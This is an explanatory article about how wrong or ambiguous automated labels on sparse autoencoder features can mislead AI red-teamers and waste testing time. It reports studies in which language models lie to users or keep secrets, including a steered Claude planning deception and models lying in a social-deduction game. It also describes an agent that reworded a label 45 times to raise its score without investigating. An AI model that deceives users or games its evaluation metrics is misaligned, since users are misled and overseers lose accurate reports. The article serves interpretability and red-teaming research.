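# False leads from mislabelled features in AI red-teaming

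## How a feature label becomes a lead for red-teamers

AI red-teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find its faults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. In black-box testing, the simplest form, a tester writes prompts and reads the replies. A tester with white-box access can also watch the numbers inside the model while it runs and use them to choose what to test next.

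People cannot interpret those numbers directly, so researchers break them up into features, which are directions or units inside the model that become active on some inputs and that people treat as standing for something. A language model then writes a short label for each feature. A tester can get an idea at a glance from a label such as "scam emails", but if the label is wrong, the tester may spend days on a behaviour the model does not have, or pass over one that it does. Many studies have measured how often labels are wrong, but hardly any have measured how much testing time the wrong ones waste.

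### Why testing hours are scarce

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits that ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Automated attackers were often limited to a fixed number of queries instead. Outside evaluators who examine a model before its release also often have little time, as well as limited access and information, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compares that figure with what evaluators have reported. In one case, the evaluation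 group Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments would take too long to develop.

AI agents have made the attacks much faster to run. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, replacing a workflow that takes weeks. But the run started from 68 goals, and somebody has to choose the goals. In 22,500 simulated attacks, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed the instructions. Success rates varied with the length of the instructions and how narrowly they named the harm, and the team concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. A label that a tester adopts as a hypothesis works much like such an instruction, because it focuses the tester on one harm whether or not the model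 is prone to it.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number in that position is its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds at that point in the text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron encodes many concepts, so reading neurons one by one reveals little.

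A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list in a more readable form. Its encoder turns the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that are left. The entries of the longer list are the features. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, slightly simplified, the rebuilt list is

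$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's original list, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ (zero or positive), $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to that feature, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

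The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

This objective has no term for meaning, so a feature comes out of training as a number and a direction. Somebody then has to work out what it responds to.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% was not captured by any feature and had no label. There were far too many features to inspect one at a time, so the team searched for interesting ones with targeted prompts and used automatic labels as a kind of variable name.

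### How a language model writes and scores a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling features. They ran about 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another language model, the explainer, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and had it write a short description of what the passages had in common. Labelling a million features cost about $200 at the time.

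A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, shows the kind of evidence the explainer gets. One feature's marked tokens include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and most readers would quickly label it "idioms". Other features are harder to label, such as one that EleutherAI describes as active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many passages where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the passages with "won't".

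To catch such errors, a scoring model uses the label to predict the feature's activity. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the scorer picks out the passages where the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. The two tests miss different errors, so a label that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, and drew the activating ones evenly across the range of activation strengths.

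Scores are usually decent but well short of perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to the earlier results.

Both scores concern only where a feature is active, not what it does to the model's output, and one can be easy to describe when the other is not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the passages that activate it. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores were, if anything, slightly easier to explain by their effects on output.

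### An invented feature, from label to test plan

In this invented example, an SAE contains a feature labelled "hiding information from the user". Its top-activating examples, the passages on which it responds most strongly, come from spy fiction. In one, a courier lies to a border guard about a roll of film; in another, a double agent gives her handler half of a report. These passages show people keeping facts from someone who had asked for them, which the explainer described in the vocabulary of chatbots. The label's detection score is 0.8, which is not surprising, since even a rough description can distinguish such scenes from random web pages.

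A red-teamer with ten working days searches the labels for words like "hide", "lie" and "deceive", and finds this one. In a trial chat, the feature responds weakly when a user asks about the assistant's confidential instructions, which looks like confirmation. The red-teamer now has a lead, meaning a hypothesis about the model's behaviour that comes from internal evidence and could take up testing time. The hypothesis is that the model conceals unwelcome facts from users. To test it, the red-teamer plans sixty conversations in which the model plays a shop assistant with a product file that mentions a safety defect, and a customer asks whether to buy the product. The red-teamer will count the answers that leave out the defect, compare them with answers from conversations in which the shop has no reason to hide anything, and read the transcripts. The test will take three days.

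By this point the plan has run together three claims:

- **Description:** the feature is active on text in which someone hides information from a user.
- **Influence:** activity in the feature changes what the model writes.
- **Behaviour:** the model hides information from users when people use it normally.

The red-teamer cares about the behaviour, but the label score evaluates only the description, which is already doubtful here. A quick check would be to test the feature on a hard negative, a text that resembles the activating passages but should not activate the feature if its label is right. One example is a spy scene in which nobody conceals anything. If the feature activates anyway, it probably tracks the genre.

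Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They treat a label as a hypothesis, and call for testing descriptions on unseen passages and hard negatives, and claims about a causal role with controlled interventions.

Templeton and colleagues found a real feature similar to the invented one. They describe it as representing secrecy or discreetness, and the passages that activate it most strongly include dialogue about black ops and a remark about donating to a synagogue under a pseudonym. They then tried steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs to see how its output changes. When they set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This is good evidence that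 the feature can influence Claude's output, but weak evidence about how Claude behaves without steering, because the feature never reached that level in their data. They also note that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

Steering can also mislead in subtler ways. As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, an intervention may change a model's answer through a route the model does not otherwise use. It may also change nothing even though the feature matters, because another part of the model performs the same function. And a feature can track a behaviour well without giving control over it. *Among Us* (2025) reports two SAE features that detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

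### Right labels with false leads, and the reverse

A false lead is a lead to a behaviour that the model does not have. A correct label can produce one as easily as a wrong label. Suppose that the invented feature responds to text about hiding information from users. It will then be active when the model explains why honesty matters or summarises a news story about a company that hid a data breach from its customers. A model needs a feature like this to process text about deception, so finding one is not evidence that the model deceives. In a real example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it was doing, and one of the most active features concerned AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warned against inferring malicious goals from this, since a model might use the same feature to explain that its training made it harmless.

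A wrong label can also lead to a real fault by luck. Suppose the invented feature tracks only spy fiction, but the red-teamer runs the sixty conversations anyway and the model leaves out the defect in twenty of them. The fault is real and worth reporting, but any other reason for trying the shop scenario would have found it too. The lead would still count as a success in the method's precision, the share of followed leads that turn out to be real. So figures for label accuracy cannot simply replace figures on wasted testing.

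The other loss is the missed behaviour, a real problem that testers leave untested because the internal evidence pointed elsewhere or looked harmless. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen. The study put language models into a party game in which a player with a secret role wins most easily by lying about it, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team steered with more than 100 features with deception-related labels, and the model kept lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. A tester who watched only the features with "deception" in their labels could easily have decided not to test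 for lying. The study is small, with between 2 and 30 games per model. It also cannot settle whether the labels were wrong or the SAEs had failed to capture the lying in any single feature, though either would have misled the tester in the same way.

It helps to start from the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had a prompt on which Claude reliably and falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. They looked at which features were active just before the false answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which a search of the labels for "lying" would have missed. When they increased its activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget.

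A false lead can cause a tester to miss other behaviours, because it takes up hours that could have gone to the best alternative test. If the invented lead is false, the tester loses whatever that test would have uncovered in the same three days, which might be nothing much or might be the worst fault in the model. The false lead at least appears in the records as a test that found nothing, while the records have no entry for a missed behaviour.

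Three kinds of labelling error contribute to these losses. A label may misdescribe even the passages that the explainer saw. It may name only one of a feature's several meanings. Or it may be based on unrepresentative examples, because the strongest activations, like the spy stories, differ from the weaker ones that a tester meets in ordinary chats.

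## How often automated labels are wrong, and what their scores miss

Recent estimates of the share of faulty labels range from 38% to about 55%, depending on the model and what counts as a fault. People made these estimates by comparing labels with the text that activates each feature. Label scores are meant to automate this check, but they miss many of the faults.

### The first tests, on neurons

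Before researchers had large SAEs to label, they labelled neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. In OpenAI's summary, the team reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. They also warned that a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since the label only describes a correlation.

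In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels, drawn at random from the top-scoring ones (0.8 or higher). GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit each label, and the team recorded whether the neuron responded. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. On average, neurons responded to 64% of the text that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top-scoring group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in the new test (the correlation was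 −0.1). When the team changed the neurons' values, they found little or no effect on the model's output.

A label can do this badly and still score well because the score rests on so few passages. GPT-4 saw ten per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The score will reveal the error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a proportion $p$ of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

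$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the error will stay hidden about 99.5% of the time. Even with 100 random passages, as in the EleutherAI pipeline's main comparisons, the chance of including one that mentions 2001 is only about 10%, and a single wrong answer in 200 barely changes the score. This matters for red-teaming because the behaviours that testers look for are rare in web text. Random passages will almost never include an assistant hiding something from a user, so they usually cannot show whether a feature labelled for that behaviour responds to it.

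### An audit of fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne did a similar check by hand for SAE features, described in a LessWrong post on their work in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and labelled them with Delphi, Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be no longer than one or two short sentences, fit edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these tests.

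This is a small sample from one layer of one model. If the features had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 52%.

Three of the nineteen failed labels were accurate but unclear. One used 89 words to list the day names and time expressions that activate a feature, when the feature turned out to track times in announcements of formal events. A label like this wastes a minute of a tester's time but is unlikely to lead them to plan the wrong test.

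Two labels were simply wrong. One described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens that end in "u". For the other, Delphi attributed a feature's activity to the word "on", although the feature responds to nouns connected with television. A tester who followed an equally wrong label about fraud or weapons would be testing for something unrelated to the feature.

Seven labels failed on sensitivity, which here means they were too broad or too narrow. A label that is too broad creates false leads, because the tester will try many situations in which the feature is inactive. For example, "video" would be too broad for one feature in the project, which responds to recorded evidence but not to music videos. A label that is too narrow is more likely to make the tester miss a behaviour, because searching for the cases it leaves out will not bring up the feature.

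The other seven labels described the text that comes before certain words and missed the feature's main role, which is to make those words more likely. For instance, one feature promotes words related to applications, but Delphi's label described only patterns in the input. The explainer had little chance of avoiding this error, because Delphi does not show it which words a feature promotes. Such errors could be especially harmful in red-teaming, where the output is what matters. A feature that promotes insults could have a harmless label about the text that usually precedes them, and a tester who searched the labels for "insult" would miss it.

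On this reading, 16 of the 50 labels (32%) could misdirect a tester, but only two (4%) name a plainly wrong subject. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not give the labels to testers, and the labelled features concern things like grammar, dates and television, so it is an inference that a faulty label could lead to a faulty test.

### Why careful labels scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne then tried to beat Delphi with an AI agent that could write its own test sentences, inspect weaker activations, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability researchers to label features by hand, using prompt tests and steering on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. They scored all three sets of labels on the same 27 features:

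| Measure | Human researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features on which the method scored best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding test converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, so no language model has to apply the label. The post's opening summary lists 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the humans' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages. The human labels' average was 16 points below Delphi's.

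The researchers had more evidence than Delphi but scored lower, apparently because they wrote more careful labels. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label scored 59%; it also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. Another feature anticipates words about applications. The human label described this role and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the researchers were trying to cover the weak activations, which are much more numerous and messier than the strong ones, and that the scoring model could not apply all the qualifications this required.

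The embedding scores fit this explanation, since the human labels come within two points of the others on the only test that doesn't need a model to apply them. But that test may be bad at telling good labels from poor ones. It is also possible that some of the human labels were worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judge them better by their own five criteria, but they wrote the labels to meet those criteria, so this is not an independent check.

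The agent could see its score, which caused a different problem. On one feature, it reworded its label 45 times to try to raise the score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed the output features, because steering did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a more successful agent, which improved on one-shot labels for Gemma 2 models. Still, a tester who sorts labels by score will tend to find short, broad descriptions at the top, whether or not they are the most accurate.

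### Sorting 16,384 features by type of failure

A bad score can come from a bad label or from a feature that has no clear meaning to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to separate the two. DECODE is a visual tool in which experts judge a small number of features and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. The team applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had three labels, written by three different language models, and each label had three scores. Three interpretability researchers independently sorted the features into five categories, in about two hours each:

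| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels capture what the activating passages have in common | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern in common | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
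| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The rarest failure shows up only when someone compares features. One expert found a feature that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that responds only to "state". Each seemed clear enough alone, but comparing them showed that the first feature arbitrarily excludes "state". If a feature for threats had a similar gap, a tester could see it not respond to some threats and wrongly conclude that the model was not representing them.

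Noisy activation accounts for most of the failures. These features have no common pattern to describe, so a better explainer would not help. The explainer writes a label anyway, and the tester sees a clear phrase attached to passages that seem unrelated. Kim and colleagues note that the category may also contain features with several separate meanings and features that are really about output, so some of these sets of passages may make sense when examined in another way.

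These percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Each expert settled the final category of only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier categorised the rest. To check the results, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours categorising 233 features. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same set and gave reasons that the author could consult. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight. The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult features, which puts the classifier at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues conclude that the results are good enough to identify noisy activation as the main failure, but that the finer categories are unreliable for individual features.

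They also tested sorting the features by fixed score thresholds, without human review. This method identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well-explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but also rejected more of the features that the reference set counts as well-explained. Stricter thresholds would let through fewer noisy features but reject more good labels.

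The experts paid little attention to the scores. One of them read the language models' descriptions before the passages, and later reversed three judgements as a result. For one feature, this expert read the description "missing", found few passages that seemed to match and marked the labels as inadequate, but later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in phrases like "citation omitted". The other two looked at the passages first and did not have this problem. This is only an anecdote about three people, but a tester who finds features by searching their labels always reads the label first.

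### Many features with the same label

An accurate label can still fail to identify a feature, because the same label may fit many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in a public collection of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The collection contains only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features in 18 layers.

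McCann also calculated how much uncertainty remains once someone has read a label. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have the label $a$, the average remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

A unique label adds nothing to this sum, and a label shared by eight features adds three bits for each of them. The result for the collection is 2.85 bits, about the same as guessing among seven equally likely features. Without labels, it would be 9.5 bits.

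Human experts wrote these labels, so the figures do not directly measure automatic labelling. McCann expects features to share machine-written labels at least as often, but did not test this. The figures may not carry over, because nearly all of the fifteen most common labels in the collection concern singulars, plurals and pronouns, and features from such a narrow area are bound to share labels more often than features from a whole SAE. Delphi's labels can also run to dozens of words, so exact repeats should be less common, though two differently worded labels can be just as hard to tell apart.

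A tester who searches for "deception" may get dozens of features with almost the same description and no indication of which one is relevant. Testing one of them reveals little about the others. This may be part of why the features with "deception" in their labels missed most of the lies in the party game described earlier. The experts who made McCann's collection sometimes added notes to distinguish similar features, for example that one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in scientific writing. A search tool that shows only the label omits these notes.

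Detection scores cannot reveal the problem because they test a label against one feature at a time. The label "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for all 101 features. McCann proposes a score that compares each feature with similar ones. A language model would see one text that activates only the feature in question and another that activates only a similar feature, and would use the label to identify which text activates the feature in question. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, no better than guessing.

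### Good scores from random networks

Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, the score labels would get if there were nothing meaningful to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers, which made the copies useless at predicting text. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, features from the random copies got about the same fuzzing scores as features from the trained original. In the smallest models, features from the trained version scored more clearly above those from the random copies.

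A likely reason is that ordinary text already has a lot of structure. A given token enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and a random network transforms that list in a consistent way, so an SAE can still learn a feature for the token. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model new random numbers for each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to around chance. Features from the random copies also tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

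The label "the word 'gun'" could be accurate for a feature in a network that has learned nothing about guns. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find only such features in trained models. Their results suggest that most care is needed with a feature labelled "weapons" that turns out to respond only to the token "gun", because a random network would also produce features like that. It is harder to explain a feature that responds to many different descriptions of concealment in the same way.

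Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they gave each feature a random starting direction and made it keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction during training. Labels for these features had an average accuracy of 0.87 on a detection-style test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restriction still left room to learn, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder trained as usual. When they froze the encoder at random values, which largely fixes what activates each feature, the scores dropped much further, though about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

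Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, a rare but dangerous behaviour may have no feature of its own, and better labelling would then not help a tester notice it.

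Testers can also be misled if they distrust the labels and start with the features that matter most to the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. They then trained a second SAE on the same data from a different random starting point. In GPT-2 and several other models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in the second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In these models, a few extremely large activations dominate the data, and each SAE reconstructs them from a different arbitrary set of features. The problem did not affect the two Gemma 2 models in the study, and Delisle and Tan largely removed it in the other models by handling the dominant direction separately.

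### False discoveries in a large search

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many places that some were bound to show a response by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on the insides of AI models has the same weakness and some deeper ones.

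Suppose a tester compares the activations of 16,384 features on a set of deceptive chats and a set of honest ones, and keeps every feature with a difference large enough to arise by chance only one time in twenty. Even if no feature has anything to do with deception, about 819 will pass. If ten features are relevant and all of them pass, they will make up only about 1% of the list. The tester will then probably pick the features whose labels sound right, and a list of 800 is likely to contain a few that do.

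The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about three in a million. This removes nearly all the chance results, but also real features with weak effects. It does not help when a result is much stronger than chance for an uninteresting reason, as with the labels from random networks.

For that problem, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the model. If $k$ of $B$ random copies give a result at least as strong as the real model does, the p-value is

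$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, provided that none of them performs as well as the real model. The team tried this on BERT, an older language model, with a simple classifier that used the model's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but the team could not distinguish its performance at any layer from its performance on 100 random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

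They also point out that several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well, a problem that better statistics cannot remove. The more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely a false one is to fit. An automatic explainer can choose almost any short English phrase, so several will often fit a set of 40 passages. "Spies" and "hiding information from the user" could both fit the invented feature from earlier.

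Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. A red-teamer could reasonably claim this exemption, since a lead is only a hypothesis and the conversations with the model are the real test. On that view, a list with 99 false leads in every hundred is acceptable if each takes a minute to dismiss, but a serious problem if each takes three days, as in the earlier shop test. A red-teamer can use the statistics to predict how many false leads a search will produce, but how much they matter depends on the time needed to check them.

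### From wrong labels to lost hours

None of these studies gave a tester a wrong label and recorded how long the tester took to give up on it, or what the tester would have found otherwise. Kim and colleagues came closest by timing their experts, who needed between half a minute and just over a minute for each judgement. But that is only the time it takes to check a feature or a pair of features.

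The studies also looked at different features from those a red-teamer would choose. Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first fifty, Huang and colleagues took high-scoring neurons, and Heap and colleagues took a random sample. A red-teamer picks labels because they sound dangerous, and the error rate among those could be much higher than the average. For example, a hypothetical SAE might have 10,000 features, of which 20 really concern deception and have correct labels. If the explainer wrongly gives a deception label to just one in 200 of the others, that adds about 50 wrong labels, and about 70% of all deception labels would be wrong. The error rate for dangerous-sounding labels could also be lower than average, if explainers rarely use such words without good reason. An audit restricted to these labels could settle this, but none of the studies included one.

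The time a team loses to wrong alarming labels depends on how testers check them as well as on the error rate. A tester who reads twenty passages that activate the feature before planning anything might discard most of the wrong labels within minutes, while one who plans tests from the label alone could lose days to a single mistake.

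## Features with several meanings and examples that hide them

A label can fit every passage the explainer was given and still mislead a tester. The feature may also activate on things those passages did not include, or fail to activate on text the label describes.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

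Here is an invented example with three concepts and two neurons:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Chess | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Bread | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to spies and chess, so anyone who looked at it alone would find a strange mixture. The model can still tell them apart by using both neurons. To measure how much a text is about spies, a later layer can multiply neuron 1's activation by 0.87 and neuron 2's by 0.5, then add the results. The sum is about 1 for text about spies and about −0.5 for text about chess or bread, and the layer can treat the negative value as zero.

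This fails when two of the concepts appear together. A text about a chess-playing spy gives activations of 0 and 1, and both concepts come out at half strength. But if each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about three texts in 10,000 contain two of them, so the model can represent an extra concept while rarely making this error.

People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, which prompted the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit responds to things that look unrelated, and superposition is only one possible reason. Another is that the unit tracks a single concept that people don't recognise. Someone discussing the post gives entropy as an example. A list of occasions when entropy rises, such as two gases mixing, could look arbitrary to a person who had never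 heard of the concept.

Researchers train SAEs to undo superposition by giving each direction its own feature, but a feature can still have several meanings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an SAE feature that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. That SAE had 4,096 features, while one with 131,072 had separate features for these meanings.

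### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the classic warning that examples can hide a neuron's other meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, and found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one collection were about song titles, those in another were about historical events with dates, and those in a third followed a different pattern. Each list alone looked like good evidence that the neuron stood for one simple concept.

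"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences in one collection that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be close to each other. They will seem to share a topic even if the neuron responds to something much more complex. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, which is relevant to SAE features because they are also directions across many neurons.

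Suppose two red teams find a unit like neuron 221 in a chat model. In one team's collection, the examples that activate the unit most are song titles, so the team labels it "song titles" and plans to test whether the model recites copyrighted lyrics. The other team labels it "dated historical events" and plans to test whether the model invents dates. Each team checks its label on fresh sentences from its own collection, and both labels pass. Each then spends three days testing a behaviour that the unit may have nothing to do with.

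If each team had first tested its label on the other's collection, both labels would probably have failed within an hour or so. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing hypotheses on several datasets. But a label that holds on both collections could still be wrong, because both may lack the rare behaviours that testers look for, as web text generally does.

### What the strongest examples leave out

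Even within one collection, the strongest passages can give the wrong impression. A feature might have an activation of around 10 on spy stories and around 4 on confidentiality clauses in contracts, with the clauses fifty times as common. The forty strongest passages will all be spy stories, so the explainer will label the feature "spy fiction", even though spy stories make up only about 2% of the passages on which the feature is active.

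Real features can behave similarly. In those that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, the messy weak activations made up more than 98% of the total and differed in content from the strongest ones. The 98% depends on where one draws the line between strong and weak, and any short list of top examples will be a tiny share of the total. The difference in content matters more, because testers mostly meet the weaker activations. In the earlier shop example, the feature labelled "hiding information from the user" responded only weakly in the trial chat, and the red-teamer took this to confirm a label that came from the strongest passages.

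The problem may be worse for the features that interest red-teamers. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped their 27 features by how much of each feature's activity came from its most common token. Where one token accounted for at least half, the best available label averaged 91.6%. Where no token reached a tenth, the best label averaged 76.7%. Each of these two groups had only five features. Still, no single word marks a text as deceptive, so a deception feature would probably be among those that are harder to label.

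*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a blog post, reports a more extreme result from a small test on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The test used 40 random features from an SAE with about 262,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each feature from the five passages that activated it most strongly. A newer Claude model then used the label to try to pick out the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth from a mixture that also contained passages that activated other features. It did about as well as chance. On a separate measure of similarity, about 40% of the labels were closer to the wrong passages than to the right ones.

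One label concerned Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. The three strongest passages discussed making money on Redbubble, but the fourth seemed to come from a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was an article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. A tester who read only the top three would have had no reason to doubt the label.

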